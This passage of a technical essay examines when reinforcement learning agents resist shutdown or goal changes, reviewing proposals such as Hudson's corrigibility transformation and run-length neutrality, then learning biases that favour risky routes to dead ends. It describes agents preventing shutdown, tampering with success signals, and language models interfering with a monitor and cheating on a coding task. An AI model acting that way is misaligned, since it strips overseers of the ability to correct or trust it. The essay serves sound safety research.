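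The theorem concerns changes the agent makes to itself, not changes other people make to it. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the information it uses to judge success. A chess program might keep the goal of winning and still alter the board display so that it appears to have won.

### When an assumption fails

The condition γᶜ > 1 − u assumes that the agent models the change, can affect it and judges it by its present reward.

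An agent that doesn't model shutdown or a change to its goal won't take even one step to prevent either, but it may damage itself or change its goal by accident.

An agent that models the risk of shutdown but can't affect it has no reason to try to prevent it, though the risk can still change the agent's route. An unavoidable 1% risk of shutdown on each step has the same effect as multiplying γ by 0.99. In the two-route example, an agent with γ = 0.99 then acts as if γ were 0.980, below the threshold of 0.987. The gamble is worth 0.865 and the safe route 0.818, so the agent gambles.

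An agent that judges outcomes by its future reward may replace its goal with an easier one. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might then aim only to survive to collect its new rewards, though it might also be indifferent to shutdown.

The present reward can also make shutdown attractive. For example, a penalty at every step has this effect if shutdown ends the penalty. A theorem by Elliott Thornley covers both cases. In the version given by *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), an agent that can influence a shutdown button will make a press less likely if it prefers the outcomes it expects while running, and more likely if it prefers those it expects after shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of influencing the button, not about the act itself. An agent rewarded only for being in the library automatically meets this assumption.

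Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what the agent learns when someone asks it to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences may take the request as a warning that continuing would be harmful. This is a good objection for such agents, but not for one with a fixed reward for a single state. That agent learns nothing about the value of the library from the request, which only raises u. If u rises from 0.1 to 0.9, an agent with γ = 0.99 will use up to 229 steps on preventing shutdown instead of 10.

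### A goal that accepts updates

Hudson proposes a way to rewrite almost any goal so that the agent has no reason to resist changes to it. People send these changes, called updates, through designated channels, and shutdown is one kind of update. Hudson calls a goal corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive such updates never changes which actions are optimal. With γ = 0.99, u = 0.1 and c = 5, an ordinary reward for reaching the library is not corrigible, because the agent prevents the update if it might lose its goal but goes directly to the library if its goal is sure to survive.

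The "corrigibility transformation" first gives the agent a free option to refuse updates, so that it has no need to spend steps preventing them. It then replaces the agent's long-term reward with an immediate one for each action:

new reward = long-term value of the action under the original goal if the agent refuses updates + δ if it accepts them.

Here δ is a small positive bonus. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so the agent maximises only this immediate reward. The agent still accounts for the distant future because the long-term value in the formula uses the original γ.

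Suppose the library is ten steps away, and treat each course of action as a single choice. With δ = 0.01, the values are:

| Course of action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse updates | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| Go directly and accept updates | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Prevent updates first, then refuse | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Prevent updates first, then accept | 0.860 | 0.870 |

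The transformed agent goes directly to the library and accepts any update on the way. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. It still avoids the cellar, because the long-term value of entering the cellar is 0 whether or not the agent accepts updates. The transformation therefore makes the agent treat shutdown differently from other ways of losing the target, which the discount factor can't do.

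Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first update signal, the agent performs as well on its original goal as an untransformed agent would. Hudson assumes that the original goal doesn't reward the agent for having a particular goal. To prove equal performance, Hudson also assumes that the same actions have the same effects whatever the agent's goal is, apart from some extra chance of the goal surviving. That second assumption could fail if people treat corrigible agents differently.

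In one test, simulated agents had to cross two squares that each sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time, but only one was a designated shutdown channel. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of runs when both squares were active and in 92% when only the designated one was. No other type of agent, including those rewarded for being shut down, accepted it in more than 10% of runs. When there was no designated signal, the transformed agents always reached the target.

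Another test used an update that changed which fruit an agent picked. The transformed agents accepted the update 98% of the time, compared with 5% for standard agents. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted it 96% of the time, but they often ignored nearby fruit to go and trigger an update.

Hudson also gave three language models instructions based on the transformed goal while a monitor checked them for cheating on a programming task. The instructions reduced interference with the monitor from 73% to 1%, but the models still tried to cheat about 90% of the time. Until someone corrects it, a corrigible agent can pursue a bad goal just as effectively as an agent that resists correction. The experiment tested only instructions, so it doesn't show what training on the transformed reward would do to a language model.

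The transformed agent has no reason to keep the update channel working. If the fastest route to the library breaks the channel, the agent takes it, because its reward is calculated as if updates didn't matter. Hudson acknowledges that agents may prevent updates as a side effect. An agent could also block them deliberately if doing so didn't lower its reward, since it would then be indifferent. Hudson therefore recommends making any disruption of the channel lower the reward at least slightly. The agent still resists changes that come through other channels, and whoever controls the designated channel can give the agent a harmful goal.

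In a complex environment, a neural network would have to estimate the long-term values in the formula. Training it to predict accurately could create an incentive to favour actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson suggests training two such predictors in competition to remove this incentive.

### Neutrality between run lengths

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, measured as the time until shutdown. They count an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. Such an agent always takes the better of two 8-step runs but chooses randomly between a 4-step run and an 8-step one.

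Their agents move around a grid collecting coins. A run ends after a set number of steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it. Each agent plays the same grid many times in a series, and the reward for a coin of value v in run i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m.

N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of this length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, set to 0.9 in the experiments.

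Suppose each run can be long or short, and the agent chose long in its first two runs. In the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for a long run and 1/0.9, about 1.11, for a short one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't tell which run it is in, so its best policy is to choose each length with probability 1/2 and collect as much as possible either way.

In the main grid, a run lasted 4 steps, or 8 if the agent pressed the button. The best available coin was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one, each for 131,072 runs. They measured "usefulness" as the expected share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. "Neutrality" was the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses both equally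 often.

| Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| New | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The ordinary agents almost always extended the run, while the new ones did so about half the time. Both types learned to collect coins at about the same speed.

A designer may not know m, so Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving it out. With one coin worth 1 and the other anywhere from 0.1 to 10, neutrality stayed above 0.5. This is a fairly weak result, because an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time also has a neutrality of about 0.5.

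Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses randomly between run lengths need not resist shutdown at random, because outside the grids an agent can usually change only the probabilities of different lengths, and must give something up to do so. An agent that lacks a preference between two lengths has no reason to give anything up to change their probabilities. They compare an agent that did so to a person who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it.

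In the library example, suppose five extra steps would reduce the risk of shutdown from 10% to 0.1%. If shutdown comes before the agent can arrive, both options are worth 0. If it doesn't, going directly is worth 0.904 and taking the extra steps first is worth 0.860. Going directly is at least as good for every run length, so the agent does that. Under Hudson's transformation, the agent compares the same two numbers. Both proposals work by removing the factor 1 − u from the agent's decision.

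Thornley and colleagues call their argument "somewhat speculative" because it depends on further assumptions about how advanced agents choose under uncertainty. Their experiments used very simple agents, each trained and tested in a single grid where pressing the button always had the same effect. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models. According to a summary of the results, also titled *Towards shutdownable agents*, the training roughly halved the average probability that the models would give something up to influence when they were shut down. Qwen's average fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. This is encouraging because the models had not met such choices in training, but a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence when it is shut down.

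Thorstad objects that neutrality can reduce performance without limit. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 1,000, a neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 500.5 coins on average instead of 1,000. The measure of usefulness doesn't show this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same length. Thornley and colleagues say their method needs little training, but that claim doesn't cover the coins the agent gives up.

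The loss has no upper limit in coins, but with two possible run lengths it is never more than half of what the agent could have collected. Outside the grids, Thorstad's objection applies to any case where a longer run is worth giving something up for. For example, a neutral robot might not go back to recharge if a flat battery counts as the end of its run. The designer would want the robot to prevent that ending but not a deliberate shutdown, and a rule based only on run length treats both the same.

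Hudson raises a different objection, that the agent treats continuing after a shutdown command as certain even when the chance of it is very small. In the library example, the comparison between 0.904 and 0.860 would be the same if the chance of continuing were one in a million. An agent that has received a shutdown command may therefore keep planning for a run that it will almost certainly not have.

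## Whether trained agents learn to keep the target reachable

The results so far concern optimal policies, which are based on the true probability of every outcome. A trained agent has to estimate these probabilities, or the values that depend on them, from a limited number of runs. Suppose the gamble route fails only 1 time in 100. At γ = 0.999, the safe route is slightly better: its value is 0.990, and the gamble's is 0.988. But an agent that has tried the gamble 100 times has a 37% chance of never having seen it fail, and in that case its estimates favour the gamble. More experience corrects this mistake, but some learning methods give wrong estimates for the gamble however much data they have.

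### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook compares two learning algorithms on a task called cliff walking. The agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, and the squares between them are a cliff. According to O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, each ordinary move gives a reward of −1, a step onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and rewards are not discounted. The code in *Numerical Computing with Python* uses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns and an exploration rate of 0.1, so the agent picks a random direction on 10% of its moves and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

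Both algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each move, they shift the estimate part of the way towards a new figure:

Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest Q in the next state

SARSA: reward + γ × the Q of the action the agent actually takes next.

Q-learning estimates what a move is worth if the agent makes no random moves afterwards. On that assumption, the best route runs right along the edge of the cliff. SARSA's estimates include the random moves, and *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that SARSA learns to keep a "safe distance" because one of those moves could take the agent off the cliff.

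That chance is substantial. On each of the ten squares beside the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the edge, so it falls on about 22% of crossings. We can calculate the return of the edge route and of a route along the far side of the grid:

| | Edge route | Far-side route |
|---|---|---|
| Moves, without exploration | 13 | 17 |
| Return, without exploration | −13 | −17 |
| Expected return, with 10% exploration | about −50 | about −23 |

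*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) repeated the comparison with the same exploration rate. Q-learning tended to walk along the edge of the cliff, while Expected SARSA, which averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one taken, quickly learned to avoid it. The paper's own method, G-learning, avoided the cliff even better.

Which agent has learned the better route depends on whether the random moves continue after training. Researchers often switch exploration off when they test a Q-learning agent, and the edge route is then the best one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that SARSA converges to the optimal values if exploration gradually falls to zero while the agent still tries every action infinitely often. Under these conditions, SARSA also learns to walk along the edge.

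An agent that falls off the cliff can still walk to the target from the start, so SARSA avoids the cliff because of the 100-point penalty, not because a fall would put the target out of reach. Suppose instead that a fall led to a dead end and the only reward was for arrival. Q-learning would still favour the edge at every γ between 0 and 1, since it calculates values as if the agent never slipped. Under SARSA, the path along the edge would succeed about 78% of the time and save four moves. If we treat the far side as free of risk, SARSA would favour it only if γ were above 0.78^(1/4), or about 0.94.

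### Distances learned from runs that arrived

SARSA learns from its falls. A method that learns only from successful runs has no information about failures, so it rates an action that sometimes reaches the target as highly as one that always does.

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, train a neural network to estimate how many steps separate two states, using pairs of states from the same recorded run. With this method, a real robot hand learned from camera images to turn a valve by 180 degrees. Training took eight hours, and a person had to choose a preferred state only ten times.

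The network's training data doesn't show how often the agent sets out for a state and fails to reach it. In the two-route example, the network would learn that the target is 2 steps away by the gamble route and 10 by the safe route. An agent that only minimised this distance would take the gamble route even if it worked once in a million attempts.

Hartikainen and colleagues give a similar example of the problem. A risky path has one intermediate state, which leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to an absorbing terminal state. A safe path has two intermediate states and always reaches the goal. The shortest learned distance is 2 whatever p is, so the agent always takes the risky path.

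Their solution is to treat the distance as a penalty on every step and minimise its total over the run. They argue that a risky action then becomes unattractive if it leads to a state far from the target. An appendix gives the objective in a simpler form, where the agent minimises

The expectation E[ 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … ] has one term for each step before the run reaches the goal or a terminal state.

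Later steps have larger multipliers, so long runs dominate the total and the agent has a reason to avoid them. But this argument assumes the agent always reaches the goal, and on the risky path it may not. The appendix also sets the cost in terminal states to 0. The risky path then has a total cost of 1 + 2γ whether it succeeds or fails, while the safe path has a total of 1 + 2γ + 3γ², so the risky path is better at every p, even p = 0. A step cost that stops when the robot falls over has the same flaw.

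If the terminal state kept adding a penalty at every step, the argument would work. At γ = 0.99, the safe path would be better unless the risky one failed less than about 3 times in 10,000. Whether the trained agent behaves this way depends on the distance to the goal that the network predicts from the terminal state. No run goes from there to the goal, so the network has no examples of this distance and can only extrapolate from other states.

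The experiments don't test the argument, because the simulated environments were deterministic. Minimising the total distance still worked much better than minimising the distance greedily, which failed on a simulated version of the valve task. Hartikainen and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the total distance worked better, since there were no lucky outcomes to correct for.

Averaging over successful runs can be reasonable when a planner must also meet a required success probability, as Roche and colleagues' planner must.

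### Relabelling failures as successes

An agent learning to reach a distant target may fail so often that it rarely receives a reward. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, lets the agent learn more from these failures by changing the target afterwards. If an agent sets out for the library and ends up in the gallery, the program stores the run a second time with the gallery as its target, so that the second copy counts as a success.

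Hindsight experience replay treats any action that led to a state as a good way of getting there. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the method is unbiased in deterministic environments, where the same actions always have the same results. Many robotics tasks are of this kind. In random environments, the method overestimates actions whose results depend on chance.

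Suppose an agent takes the gamble route ten times, reaching the target nine times and the dead end once. The program then adds one copy of each run, with the run's final state as its target. Nine copies are successes at reaching the original target. The tenth is a success at reaching the dead end, so it doesn't count against the gamble. For the original target, the agent now has 18 successes in 19 examples, a success rate of 94.7% instead of 90%. At γ = 0.99, the gamble is better than the safe route only if it succeeds just over 92% of the time or more, so one copy per run is enough to change the agent's choice. Ten thousand runs with the same 90% success rate would also give an estimate of 94.7%.

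Researchers have proposed several corrections. *ARCHER* (2018) changes the rewards to counter the bias. *USHER* (2022) uses importance sampling, which weights examples so that their average matches the true probabilities. This method raised success rates in a range of environments with random outcomes. Its derivation doesn't cover limited data, which the paper leaves for future work.

### Asking for a high return

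Some methods turn reinforcement learning into a prediction problem. A model such as Decision Transformer learns from recorded runs to predict an agent's action, given the current state and the total reward the agent went on to receive. To use the model, an operator specifies a high total reward, and the model outputs the actions that usually came before a total that high.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show why this can go wrong. In their gambling example, the recorded agent chose equally often among three actions. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half of the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble. Of the runs that received exactly 1, two thirds took the certain action and one third took the −2.5 gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles one time in three, for an average return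 of

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17.

The two-route example gives an even worse result. At γ = 0.99, a successful gamble has a return of 0.98, the safe route has 0.904, and a failed gamble has 0. If the operator asks for the highest return in the data, only successful gambles match, so the model always takes the gamble route, however rarely the gamble works. An operator who asked for 0.904 would get the safe route, but would have to know in advance that this was the best return the agent could count on.

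Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, such a model reliably achieves the outcome the operator asks for if and only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's random events. A gamble that succeeds 90% of the time doesn't meet this condition, because it succeeded in every run that reached the target.

Their correction, ESPER, first sorts the recorded runs into groups. Training rewards groupings that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes groupings that help predict the environment's next state, so the groups should differ in what the agent did and not in how lucky it was. ESPER then calculates each group's average return and trains the model to choose actions according to that average. In the two-route example, all the gambles, successful or not, would ideally go into one group with an average of 0.882, and the safe runs into another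 with an average of 0.904. An operator who asked for the highest available figure would get the safe route.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling example and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes neglected the rightmost column, so a policy of always playing there could win by luck. In a simplified version of the puzzle 2048, the agent got a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the values of actions from recorded data. The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

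| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The size of the improvement in Connect Four is unclear because the paper reports Decision Transformer's return as 0.8 in a table but as no more than 0.2 in the text. The gambling result is easier to interpret. Conservative Q-Learning solves the gambling task without any correction because it averages over good and bad outcomes instead of selecting the good ones.

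In the game 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better with all 5 million recorded frames than with 5% of them, as the theory predicts. ESPER did improve with more data, but it needs an accurate model of the environment, and its results can vary with how it happens to group the runs. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns as goals, not with target states.

### Learning where the dead ends are

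Even an algorithm that counts failures correctly can take a long time to learn how bad a dead end is. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues consider environments where the agent keeps acting after it enters a dead end but can no longer earn positive reward. They point out that exploration is especially difficult when there are many dead ends and the rewards are far from the start. In *Dead-End Discovery and Secure Exploration via Large Language Models*, Polar, de Barros and colleagues add that learning may then take too many steps to be practical.

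Suppose a Q-learning agent in the two-route example has a step cost of 1 and γ = 0.99. It knows everything except the cost of the dead end, which it estimates at 0. The true cost is 100, and the agent will prefer the gamble until its estimate rises above about 77. If each update moves the estimate halfway towards the newly calculated cost, this takes 296 steps in the dead end. The estimate rises slowly because the newly calculated cost is only the step cost plus the discounted old estimate. An arrival reward avoids this delay if the estimates start at 0, because 0 is then the correct value of the dead end.

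An agent in a dead end also can't learn more about the rest of the environment unless someone moves it. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore assumes that the agent can reset whenever it gets stuck. The designer has to keep these resets out of the agent's estimates. If the program records a reset as an ordinary move from the dead end to the start, the agent learns that it can try the gamble again. If the reset counts as one step and γ = 0.99, the agent would accept a two-step gamble with a success rate of about 26%, even though its first failure in actual use would be permanent.

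Without discounting, the estimated cost of a dead end keeps rising because every further step there adds to it. Pereira and de Barros address this problem with two algorithms in their 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference paper. Finite-Penalty Q-learning applies the finite penalty D from planning to Q-learning, which caps the estimate for a dead end. Dual Dyna-Q is a model-based method from the Dyna family, in which the agent learns a model of the environment from its experience and uses that model for additional practice.

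Pereira and de Barros tested both algorithms on grid navigation and on planning problems written in Probabilistic PDDL, a language for describing tasks with random outcomes. They report that the algorithms reached the goal reliably at low cost and significantly outperformed standard model-free and discounted methods. They also argue that discounting can lead to suboptimal goal-reaching behaviour. This is true when γ is too low for the problem, so a discounted method's poor result may be due more to the choice of γ than to discounting itself.

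A fixed penalty is only one way to weigh cost against success. Polar, Delgado and Freire consider this trade-off for learning agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Utility-Based Semantic for Goals* and note that reinforcement learning researchers have studied it little.

### Large models

None of these experiments tested whether a large language model keeps a target reachable. The agents crossed small grids, played simple games or controlled robots, and most of them learned one task from scratch. A language model has already been trained on a lot of text about which actions are irreversible, so it may avoid a dead end it has never entered. Polar, de Barros and colleagues propose using language models in roughly this way, to help another agent find dead ends, but their proposal does not show that a language model avoids dead ends when pursuing its own target.

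Ayoub and colleagues trained language models with a discounted reward for correct answers, but they measured accuracy and length. Their models didn't choose between a short route with a known risk and a longer one without that risk.

Paster and colleagues argue that more data and larger models can't correct the error in return-conditioned methods. Their proof supports this for a model that imitates whatever preceded a good outcome, but it doesn't cover language models trained in other ways. The same bias could arise if a developer trained a model only on its successful attempts. Suppose the model can save time by changing a database without making a backup, and this destroys the data one time in ten. If the developer discards the failed attempts, the shortcut works in every remaining example. Reinforcement learning that also scores the failures could correct this if the model tries the shortcut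 often enough in training and losing data lowers the score.
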